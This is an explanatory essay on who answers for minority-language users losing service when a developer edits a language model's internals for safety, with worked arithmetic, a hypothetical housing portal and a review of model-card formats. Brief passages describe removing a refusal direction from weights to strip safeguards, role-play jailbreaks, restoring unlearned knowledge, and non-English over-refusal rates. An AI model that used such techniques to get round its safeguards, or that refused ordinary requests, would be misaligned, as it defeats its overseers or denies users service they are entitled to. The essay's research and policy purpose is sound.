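# Accountability when a safety edit to a model's internals degrades service for some users

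## What a safety edit changes inside a model, and how users can lose service

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and many text-processing services. A safety edit is a deliberate change to such a model's weights (the stored numbers that training sets) or to the numbers it computes as it runs, made to reduce a risk. For example, a developer can suppress an internal signal that accompanies harmful answers, add one that accompanies safe answers, or train the model until it loses a body of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

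Such an edit can have unintended side effects on the model's behaviour. The damage may fall on a small group, such as people whose names come from a minority language, while everyone else notices nothing. Few authors have written about what the developer then owes the people who lose out, and there appears to be no documented case of an internal edit making a live product handle minority-language names worse. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related work, such as laboratory measurements of edits. The basic mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

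### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then process the list in turn, each computing a new list from the previous one. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and those from the last layer determine which word comes next.

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space that nobody can draw, but the same geometry applies, and one can speak of moving in a direction through it. A good deal of research rests on the hypothesis that models represent properties of a text as directions in this space. Researchers call such a property a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give "is written in French" and "mentions a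 dog" as examples. They write an activation h as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text at hand.

A later part of the model can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the direction has length 1, the dot product, which we will call the readout, is how far the activation extends along that direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

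Researchers can look up the directions in a toy model, but Shi and colleagues stress that they usually don't know a trained network's features and have to estimate them from the activations. A developer who removes "the weapons direction" is therefore removing an estimate of it.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. A standard way to find v starts with two sets of prompts, one that brings the behaviour out and one that suppresses it. The researcher averages the activations over each set, subtracts the second average from the first, and scales the result to length 1. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. The developer then adds αv at a chosen layer for every token. A positive α strengthens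 the behaviour and a negative α weakens it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The weights don't change, and the developer can switch the addition off.

Plain addition shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, whatever the text is about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a paper on models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, compares addition with a cap, which is more selective. The cap changes an activation only when its readout along v exceeds a limit τ, and then reduces the readout to τ. A lower τ strengthens the intended effect but also has more effect on everything else the model does.

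Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested a threshold rule as a safety measure. They estimated a direction that separates a model's usual assistant manner from the other characters it can play, and kept activations from dropping below a typical value along it. They applied the rule to two open models, in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get round safeguards fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the benchmarks had about 3,100 items in total, and a fault that affected only a handful of them would barely change any of the scores.

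Ablation takes a component out of the model's computation. To remove a direction d of length 1:

h → h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far the activation extends along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h·d is 3 and the activation becomes (0, 4), which has no component along d. Ablation is therefore a kind of steering in which the strength varies with each activation.

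A developer can ablate the direction d while the model runs, or permanently by altering the weights so that they no longer write anything along d. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the permanent version to erase knowledge of chosen concepts, which can serve as a safeguard. It borrows the technique from Arditi and colleagues, who used it to remove a safeguard. They showed in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request, and that projecting this direction out of the weights removes the refusals.

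### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model lose specified knowledge. The clean way would be to delete the offending texts and train again from the beginning, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, judge that impractical for large models because of the computing cost. Developers instead train the existing model a little further, on two collections of text. The forget set covers the hazardous subject. The retain set stands in for everything the model should keep. Training then minimises a combined penalty:

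L = L_forget + λ·L_retain

The number λ sets the weight given to the retain set. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget term reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability that the model produces the texts in the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), an overview of unlearning methods, reports that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can badly degrade the rest of the model, which is why the retain term is included.

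*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) works on the activations instead. Its forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice who lacks the knowledge. Its retain term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text. The paper also introduced a now common test of the result, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the ideal edited model scores about 25 percent on the hazard questions, the same as guessing, and close to the original model on MMLU. In that paper's tests, some older methods reached 25 percent on the hazard questions only with a substantial drop in MMLU score.

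Unlearning can be done without changing the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classes steering as transient and unlearning as a lasting change, but some methods have features of both. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while the MMLU score fell from 58.90 to 58.05.

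A fall of 0.85 points looks like a rounding error, and perhaps it is one. But it is a net change in an average, and it says nothing about which questions the model now gets wrong. The choice of retain set raises a similar worry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used Wikitext, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. A penalty computed on those articles protects the skills that those articles exercise. A skill they seldom call on, such as splitting a minority-language surname in the right place, gets protection only so far as it shares machinery with the rest. (This is an inference from how the penalty works. The paper did not test names.)

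### Superposition: why one edit reaches several features

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for exactly 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by representing features as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

Shi and colleagues give a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is present, at strength t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A later step that replaces negative numbers with zero then recovers the right answer exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, which is also what an empty text would produce. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

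Features inside a model can share directions, which makes it hard to edit one feature alone. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that when features compete for the same directions, "modifying one inevitably perturbs others". How much it perturbs them is less certain. Crowding alone forces rather little overlap between any given pair. A classical result, the Welch bound, shows that if n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and n is larger than m, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) or more. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 0.03, and an overlap of 0.03 would do no visible harm.

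Larger overlaps need another explanation. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where a model groups features because they are related. The days of the week, for example, may share a small region because the model has to represent their order. Similarly, a group's names might lie near a weapons direction if most of the text containing those names was war reporting. This example is conjecture, but an overlap of this kind would matter if a safety edit targeted the weapons direction.

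### A worked example

Let u be the direction of a feature that marks a string as a personal name, and let c be its cosine with the direction d that the developer removes. Both have length 1. Suppose an activation carries only the name feature, at strength a, so that h = au and the readout along u is a. Since h·d = ac, ablation subtracts acd. The readout of what remains is

a − (ac)·c = a(1 − c²)

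So the edit multiplies the readout by 1 − c². *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the same expression for the squared length of what remains of an overlapping direction.

Suppose a later step in the model treats a string as a name only if the readout is at least 1.6. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Majority-language names | Minority-language names |
|---|---|---|
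| Cosine with the removed direction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Readout before the edit | 2 | 2 |
| Readout after the edit | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| Reaches the threshold of 1.6? | Yes | No |

Before the edit, the model handled both groups equally well. The edit removes 1 percent of one group's signal and 25 percent of the other's, so the first group stays above the threshold and keeps its full service, while the second falls below it and loses service completely. With these figures, a group reaches the threshold at a cosine of about 0.45. A group that started closer to the threshold, with a readout of 1.7, would fail at a cosine of only 0.25. Steering does the same kind of damage, but it changes the readout by αc, so with α = −1 the two groups would end at 1.9 and 1.5.

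Real activations carry many features at once, which push the readout up or down, and later layers can dampen or enlarge a disturbance. In practice, the cosine is a poor guide to side effects. Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering in three open models, and similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation. A developer can therefore use the arithmetic to understand how a loss can arise, but not to predict which groups it will affect.

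Researchers have produced the effect deliberately. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. In 30 of these networks, they placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the network to suppress B only at the output left A's error unchanged.

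At least in this toy setting, the edit that spared the neighbour was also easier to undo. It left B in the network, and when the researchers restored a single number, a measure of how well the network detected B rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. For hazardous knowledge, that is a serious defect, since someone with access to the weights might bring the knowledge back.

Another of their results bears more directly on responsibility. Unless the two directions lie on the same line, a linear edit can remove d completely and leave u unchanged. Such an edit stretches some other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5 and about 2.3 at 0.9. In the invented example, a developer could therefore have protected the minority-language names with fairly little stretching, but only if the developer had known that the name feature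 was there and needed protecting.

### Two safeguards that leave the trained model alone

People often confuse safety edits with data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous texts before training so that the model never acquires the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering greatly weakened a model's knowledge of biological threats while preserving its general knowledge, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. Filtering can also leave a model weak at a task, but no earlier version of that model did the task better, so users can't point to a service they have lost.

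Some safety methods combine training with an edit to the model's internals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes methods that gather the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can remove, or ablate, that part before release. This yields two models, and the developer could give the one that keeps the capability only to trusted users.

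Safety edits are also commonly confused with output filters, which check a finished answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Qiu and colleagues list output filtering among the methods of unlearning at run time, whereas Afdideh and colleagues leave output guardrails out of their taxonomy because these do not modify the model. The narrower usage fits the question of accountability better. A filter can fail a group of users by blocking harmless answers that contain their names, but the model can still process those names as well as before, and removing the filter restores the service.

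### A hypothetical case: the housing portal

The following case is hypothetical. No such portal, council or incident exists so far as anyone has reported.

A developer supplies a language model to businesses and public bodies. The developer worries that the model could help someone build a weapon, so it edits the model to weaken its knowledge of how to do so. The test results look good, with the score on hazard questions dropping to near chance and the general-knowledge average falling by less than a point. The developer releases the edited model as an update.

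A town council runs its housing application portal on this model. The council is the deployer, the body that offers a service built on someone else's model. The model picks out the applicant's name on each form and matches it against the council's records. After the update, it begins to misread names from one minority language. For example, it takes half of a two-part surname for a place, or drops a particle that belongs to the name. The records then fail to match, so the portal marks the form as incomplete and the applicant loses a place in the queue, even though forms just like it went through the week before. This is a capability regression, meaning that after a change the model does worse at a task it used to do correctly.

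Suppose the portal handles 10,000 applications a year, 100 of them from this group, and that 40 of those 100 now fail. Accuracy over all applicants drops by 0.4 percentage points, which a busy council could easily put down to chance. Within the group, it drops by 40 percentage points. The council changed nothing and cannot see the model's activations. The applicant knows only that the portal rejected the form. Which of the two organisations would be legally responsible is a separate question. So is whether the edit caused the failures at all, because an update usually contains other changes.

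There are four main views of what the developer owes in such a case. The first is that keeping weapons knowledge out of reach matters enough to make some loss of service acceptable. The second allows the edit but requires the developer to test its effects on each group of users and publish the losses. The third is that disclosure is not enough, and the developer must restore the service or compensate the people who lost it. The fourth is that developers should edit a model's internals only when no other safeguard would work.

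## The view that safety comes first and some loss of service is acceptable

A developer who puts safety first can accept the housing portal's failures without thinking them trivial. If the model helps someone build a weapon, people may die who never used the model, never agreed to the risk and had no way to opt out of it. An applicant whose surname is misread loses some time and perhaps a place in the queue, and the council can restore the place once it notices. The council can also change supplier. And while the developer checks an edit against every language and naming custom it can think of, the model stays in service with its dangerous knowledge.

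### The argument in numbers

The expected cost of an event is its cost multiplied by its probability. Let p be the chance that, in a given year, someone uses the unedited model to cause a disaster. Let H be the cost of the disaster and r the fraction of the chance that the edit removes. On the other side, let n be the number of times a year that the edit makes the service fail somebody, and c the average cost of a failure. The edit is worth making if

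p × r × H > n × c

The figures here are invented. Suppose 500 councils use the portal and each has 40 failed applications a year, so that 20,000 failures at $500 each cost $10 million. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $10 billion, that its chance is 0.5 percent a year, and that the edit halves this chance. The edit then averts an expected loss of $25 million a year, for a net benefit of $15 million.

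| Input | Assumed value | The edit stops paying if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a disaster (H) | $10 billion | below $4 billion |
| Yearly chance without the edit (p) | 0.5% | below 0.2% |
| Share of the chance removed (r) | 50% | below 20% |
| Failures a year (n) | 20,000 | above 50,000 |
| Cost of a failure (c) | $500 | above $1,250 |

Each input can be wrong by a factor of 2.5 before the answer reverses, but some are much easier to estimate than others. A developer could estimate n and c reasonably well by asking a sample of councils. Nobody can estimate p that well, because there is no series of past disasters to count, and r is hardly better known. The result therefore depends mostly on guesses about p and r, made by a company that wants to release its product.

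When H is very large, it dominates the calculation. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the edit averts an expected $25 billion a year, and no plausible number of misread names will outweigh that. Defenders of the view may welcome this result, but the same arithmetic would also favour an edit that removed only a thousandth of the risk and failed every applicant in the group. And since half the risk remains after the original edit, it would also give a strong reason to withdraw the model altogether.

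The $500 figure is doubtful too, because it assumes that somebody catches the mistake and puts the applicant back in the queue. An applicant who spends another year in temporary housing has probably lost far more than $1,250, and losses that large outweigh the benefit of the edit.

The argument about delay uses the same terms. Suppose the model will be in service for twelve more months, and three months of testing would expose the fault and lead to a repaired edit that protects equally well but spares the names. The toy experiments by Samanta and colleagues give some reason to think such repairs exist, provided the developer knows what to protect. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the options compare as follows.

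| Option | Net benefit over the year |
|---|---|
| Edit now and never test | $15 million |
| Test for three months, then apply the repaired edit | $18.75 million |
| Edit now, test meanwhile, repair after three months | $22.5 million |

With these numbers, the best option is to edit at once and test straight afterwards. Delaying the edit for a test that takes longer than 4.8 months is worse than not testing at all, so the complaint about exhaustive testing is partly right, but urgency justifies only postponing the test, not skipping it.

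The argument also assumes that the unedited model is already in use. If the model is new, the developer can hold it back, which deprives customers of a product but creates no new hazard. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, held back a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access only to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity firms, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

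### What Anthropic and Moonshot have done

No developer appears to have publicly defended an internal edit that caused a particular group of users to lose service. The closest disclosures come from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they concern hacking skills. Both companies acted during training rather than editing a finished model, but their disclosures are still useful evidence of how developers trade capability for safety and what they report afterwards.

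Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means weakening those skills more than others. The announcement doesn't describe the method. The scores are consistent with some success. Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at software engineering in general, but it scored 73 percent on a hacking benchmark called CyberGym, against 74 for Opus 4.6, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's test results by the blogger thezvi. In attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox, full successes rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, though partial successes nearly doubled, from 22.8 to 45.2 percent. Outsiders can't tell how much the measure contributed without scores for a version trained in the ordinary way.

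With Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic took the simpler course of leaving cyber tasks out of training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says this was intentional and that the model still improved substantially on such tasks because it became more capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, shows how large the improvement was. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, which is better at hacking, all with Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off.

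| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits of Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

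The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found an even smaller gap. An early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the institute's simulated network attacks. The institute judged it capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once it had access. The simulations had no active defenders, but the finding still supports the premise that the harm is serious. It is less encouraging about the remedy, because general progress added more capability than leaving out the cyber tasks held back. A developer who relied on this measure alone could easily overestimate r.

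Moonshot offered a cleaner comparison when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier K3 with much more training. It is open-weight, so outsiders can download, run and modify it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training texts and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning so that a freely available model would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 percent, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

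How much safety the filtering gained depends on what else attackers can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 had scored 33.3 percent on the same test and that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7. Only the unfiltered version would have given attackers a better tool than V4.1-Flash. If the scores are a fair guide, the filtering denied attackers about 5 points of capability rather than 9.5, because they could use V4.1-Flash instead. That is enough to meet Moonshot's stated aim, but the same reasoning lowers r for any developer whose competitors don't take similar measures.

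Anthropic didn't mention any unintended side effect of the cyber measure, on a language, a group of users or anything else, though its Opus 4.7 announcement does mention some drawbacks of upgrading. For example, a new way of splitting text into tokens can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, which matters to customers who pay by the token.

The Opus 5 system card acknowledges that "output quality varies by language". Anthropic ran three multilingual tests, the widest covering 44 languages, and reported the results as averages, which would barely change if the model got worse at one language. The card also compares Opus 5 with other Claude models that differ from it in many ways, so even a visible drop in one language would be hard to trace to the missing cyber training.

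Opus 4.7 wrongly refused 0.28 percent of harmless test requests overall but only 0.05 percent of those in English, thezvi notes. The rate in other languages was therefore more than five times the English rate. Nothing connects this gap to the cyber measure, and Opus 4.6 had a higher overall rate, at 0.71 percent.

Moonshot AI reported "consistent gains in every domain" for K3.1 Pro over K3, but a skill could have improved on K3 and still be worse than it would have been without the filtering. The only comparison of the filtered and unfiltered versions in AsiaOne's news report is the exploit test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of its cyber measures frank, and unusual for a model launch, but cautions that the announcement is not a technical report. Moonshot was very well placed to look for side effects because it had two similar versions of one model, with and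 without the safety measures. Running both on a few thousand forms filled with names from many languages would add little work to the exploit test.

### Who bears the loss

Comparing total harm averted with total losses leaves out who bears the losses. Suppose the edit in the invented example protects a country of 50 million people equally. The $25 million of harm it averts each year then comes to 50 cents per person. The minority-language group consists of 50,000 applicants, 100 at each of 500 councils, and each has a 40 percent chance of a $500 failure, an expected loss of $200. Together they receive $25,000 worth of protection and bear $10 million in expected losses, while everyone else is protected and bears none of these losses. The $25 million gain is large enough to compensate the group in full, but the comparison of totals gives the same result whether or not anyone compensates them.

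This is an old objection to adding up gains and losses across different people, and I think defenders of the safety-first view need to answer it.

One reply is that nobody knew beforehand which users the edit would harm. Averaged over the whole country, the failures cost 20 cents per person and the protection is worth 50 cents, so someone who didn't know which group they belonged to should accept the edit. This argument works if the losses fall at random. But if developers check their edits mostly against English text, the same small groups may be harmed every time, and their losses could add up.

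One could also add up the gains and losses but give more weight to losses to people who are badly off, as economists sometimes do. In the example, multiplying the applicants' losses by 2.5 is enough to cancel the edit's advantage. People waiting for council housing could reasonably be given a weight of that size.

A better defence of the view compares what each individual stands to suffer instead of adding up small losses and gains across people. Someone who would die in an attack has a stronger claim than someone who loses a place in a queue, however many people are in the queue. The complaint about totals doesn't apply to this defence, but the doubts about p and r do, because it works only if the edit would really prevent deaths. It also doesn't justify a loss that the developer could have avoided with a slightly different edit.

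### Making the measure provisional

The unfairness is easier to accept if it's temporary. A developer can treat the edit as an emergency measure, set a date to review it, and commit to repairing or withdrawing it if the losses are worse than expected. In the invented example, a repair after three months cuts the applicants' losses over the year from $10 million to $2.5 million. Steering suits this approach because the developer can switch it off, whereas reversing an edit to the weights requires keeping the old version.

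A safeguard can change with experience, as Anthropic's request filters did. Anthropic introduced them with Opus 4.7, partly to learn from their use before releasing models as strong as Mythos Preview more widely. They block requests that look like high-risk hacking, and security professionals can apply for an exemption. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic expected the new model's filters to trigger about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. The company now let users search source code for vulnerabilities, and in its own apps it passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 by default. It also sampled real traffic to measure how often the filters blocked purely defensive tasks.

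Filters suit this sort of review because each block leaves a record that the developer can count, and an exemption restores the service at once. (An exemption can't restore a skill the model never learned, so it does less for a security team that needs a skill Anthropic left out of training.) A faulty edit leaves no such record. When the portal mistakes half of a surname for a place, the answer looks ordinary, so the developer has no reason to examine it. Unless someone tests names or asks the councils, there will be no complaints on file at the review date and the edit will stay.

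Review also depends on the developer still being able to change the model. Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3.1 Pro, but every organisation running its own copy would have to install the correction, and the people the model had failed would have to wait until then. Because publishing the weights gives up most of the power to correct a mistake, a developer of open-weight models has more reason to test first, and holding the weights back in the meantime creates no new hazard.

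## The view that losses must be tested and published group by group

The argument for testing group by group starts from problems like the one in the housing portal case, where the developer, the council and the applicant each see too little to notice the fault. A developer can answer for a loss only if someone has measured it, and the people affected can seek a remedy or another product only if someone tells them about it.

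If the developer had tested the portal's task on minority-language names before and after the edit and published the drop in performance, the council could have asked a clerk to check those names by hand, kept the old version for matching records, or looked for another supplier. An applicant could have pointed to a known fault instead of trying to prove one from a single rejected form. Because few companies want to publish such a result, the developer would also have had a good reason to repair the edit first.

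Under this view, the developer may make the edit however large the loss, and if the edit is urgent, the tests can come afterward. Even someone who puts safety first needs the tests to estimate how much the edit degrades service.

### Model cards

The idea goes back to the model card, a document of one or two pages that accompanies a released model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers break down test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex. They were responding to products whose faults were found only after release, when people were affected. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Medicine already had a similar rule, because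 the US Food and Drug Administration began in 1998 to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

Several parts of the card are relevant to a safety edit. The developer states how the version differs from earlier ones and what steps it took to reduce risks. It also gives results by group, says whether the test data left out any relevant group, and provides an address for comments. Mitchell and colleagues expected some readers to be people affected by the model, who might use the card to "pursue remedies".

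"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a worked example close to what a safety edit would need. It compares two versions of a classifier from the company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is, using template sentences that differ only in the identity term inserted. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better after Jigsaw's team had worked on the bias. The change was meant to help these groups, but the paper's charts of the two versions would have shown a loss just as clearly.

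The template doesn't require such a pair, though. A developer could write "reduced knowledge of weapons" in the version field and never run the old and new versions on the same test. The developer also chooses the groups. Age and gender are fairly obvious choices for a smile detector, another of the worked examples, but a general language model has users in hundreds of languages, and a developer could easily overlook surnames from one of them.

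### What the newer formats would reveal about an edit

In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) propose Fairness Cards with eight mandatory fields. In one field, "Mitigations & tradeoffs", the developer lists its interventions, the failures they introduce and how it measured the trade-off with usefulness. They also recommend repeating the same tests after release and publishing the changes. Together, these steps would put a safety edit and its side effects in one document. Vladimirova and colleagues don't expect safety work to make models fair by itself, because it usually aims at average behaviour, which can improve while the worst-off group falls further behind.

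One of their experiments shows why the tests before and after an edit have to be identical. They had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about a Christian or Muslim man or woman in one of four jobs, then counted the texts containing words from a list of stereotypes, such as "submissive" or "fanatical". The rate for the worst-off group was 23 percent in stories and 4 percent in personnel memos. An auditor who objects to anything above 5 percent would fail the model on the stories and pass it on the memos. A developer who tested the old version on one form of text and the new version on another could likewise find a loss where there was none, or miss a real one.

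A Fairness Card would probably not expose the misread surnames if the developer followed the filled-in examples. Those examples group people by combinations of gender and religion, not by language, and mainly measure stereotypes, demeaning language and refusals. Mistaking half of a surname for a place is none of these. But the card also has room for paired prompts that are identical except for the group, and two housing forms that differ only in the name would expose the fault. According to the proposal, the cards don't directly address unfair decisions about jobs, credit or services. A decision about someone's place in a housing queue is of the same kind.

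*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety card for open-weight models. The template includes safety training, known failures, untested areas, a contact and a date for the next review. Its box for regression testing covers only tests "for safety degradation", and the template excludes performance tests unrelated to safety. A developer whose edit made the model safer but worse at handling surnames could therefore tick every relevant box truthfully. The only mention of editing a model's parameters concerns people who do it to remove safeguards, an emphasis that makes sense for open-weight models. The loss in the portal case would appear on the card only if the developer already knew of it and listed it as a known failure.

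*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) deals with languages more directly. Its format lists the languages in which a model was tested, since a claim to support a language doesn't show that anyone tested the model in it. Dhar and colleagues tried the format on three models. The release blog for Qwen3-4B-Base mentioned training on 119 languages but didn't clearly identify which were tested, so they had to work through the benchmarks separately to arrive at 63. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed the languages the model was "trained to work on", but they couldn't establish which of these Google had tested.

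EvalCards also have the most complete complaints process. The developer provides a form for challenging results, names the team responsible and publishes its deadlines for replying. If a complaint is right, the developer corrects the card or runs more tests. But the format has no place for an earlier version's scores. It also gives one score per benchmark rather than one per language, so a loss in one of Qwen3's 63 languages would barely change the score.

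*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of tool with a similar name, a database of about 102,000 published test results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Readers can trace each score to a split, which is a part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test. If a benchmark had a split for each language, and somebody had published results for the model before and after the edit, a reader could find the loss in the database.

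The database can't supply results that nobody published, and its benchmarks are mostly in English. To combine sources, the software also matches different labels for the same model. The paper's examples include "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which is a dated version. If the software merged an edited version with its predecessor, readers could no longer tell which results came before the edit.

### What audits of existing documents found

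In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. A search for words connected with bias or homogenisation found at least one in 183 cards, though a single vague warning would be enough to count. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

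Earlier research had similar findings. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating cards automatically, cites a large study by Liang and colleagues in which sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises a study of 256 cards, which found that when developers wrote about ethics, they most often discussed risky behaviour, intended uses and ways of reducing risk. Developers evidently do describe their safety measures, so the difficulty is more in getting them to report the losses those measures cause.

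Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at documents for five leading models and at 100 model cards from Hugging Face. The documents used 947 different section headings, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics, while about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

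They then scored 50 models out of 100. Their software searched for public documents, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, only mentioned or absent. Some leading companies reached about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent.

Readers could learn very little about the portal from a high score. Mamirov and colleagues give fairness and bias 3 points out of 100 and version history 1 point, so a developer could omit both and still score 96. They also write that safety interventions rarely lead developers to update their documents. That would matter a great deal here if true, but it is an observation they did not measure, because they studied documents at a single point in time.

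*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked companies very differently from the Atlas. It scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though many of the questions had changed, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95. Elon Musk's company xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14, although the Atlas had placed xAI among the best, at about 80 percent. Both results could be right, because the Atlas gives most weight to safety tests and serious risks, whereas the Index also covers such things as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. A council could not use either score to find out whether an edit had affected its applicants.

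Published results are also hard to check. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results in their database lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. Only one party had reported a result for 98 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark, so a council that doubted a developer's figures would usually have no other result to compare them with.

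*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that reporting on bias had declined over time, and that developers' own reports were much less detailed than those of outside evaluators. Meta, for example, reported bias tests thoroughly for its OPT models and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

### A draft edit record for the housing portal

The draft below puts a safety edit, its effect on each group and the person responsible on a single page, which none of the formats above does. It combines fields from those formats with a few additions, and no developer is known to use anything like it. All the entries are invented, and they assume that the developer tested the edit, found the loss and released the model anyway.

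| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target risk | Help with building weapons |
| Method and layer | Further training to remove knowledge (unlearning), applied to the middle layers |
| Strength | Strongest of three settings tried. Score on hazard questions fell from 61% to 26%, where guessing gives 25% |
| Baseline version | Version 4.2 without the edit. It scored the same as version 4.1, the previous release, on the name tests |
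| Groups and languages tested | Names from the majority language and from minority languages A and B, on 200 housing forms each |
| Names read correctly, before and after | Majority language: 98% and 98%. Language A: 96% and 56%. Language B: 95% and 94% |
| Groups not tested | Names from nine other languages that councils report among their applicants, and double surnames that combine two languages |
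| Action on the loss | Councils advised to check language A names by hand. Version 4.1 remains available to them for matching names |
| Release approved by | Head of safety and head of product, both named, with the date |
| Complaints | Online form and telephone number, open to applicants and councils. Reply within ten working days |
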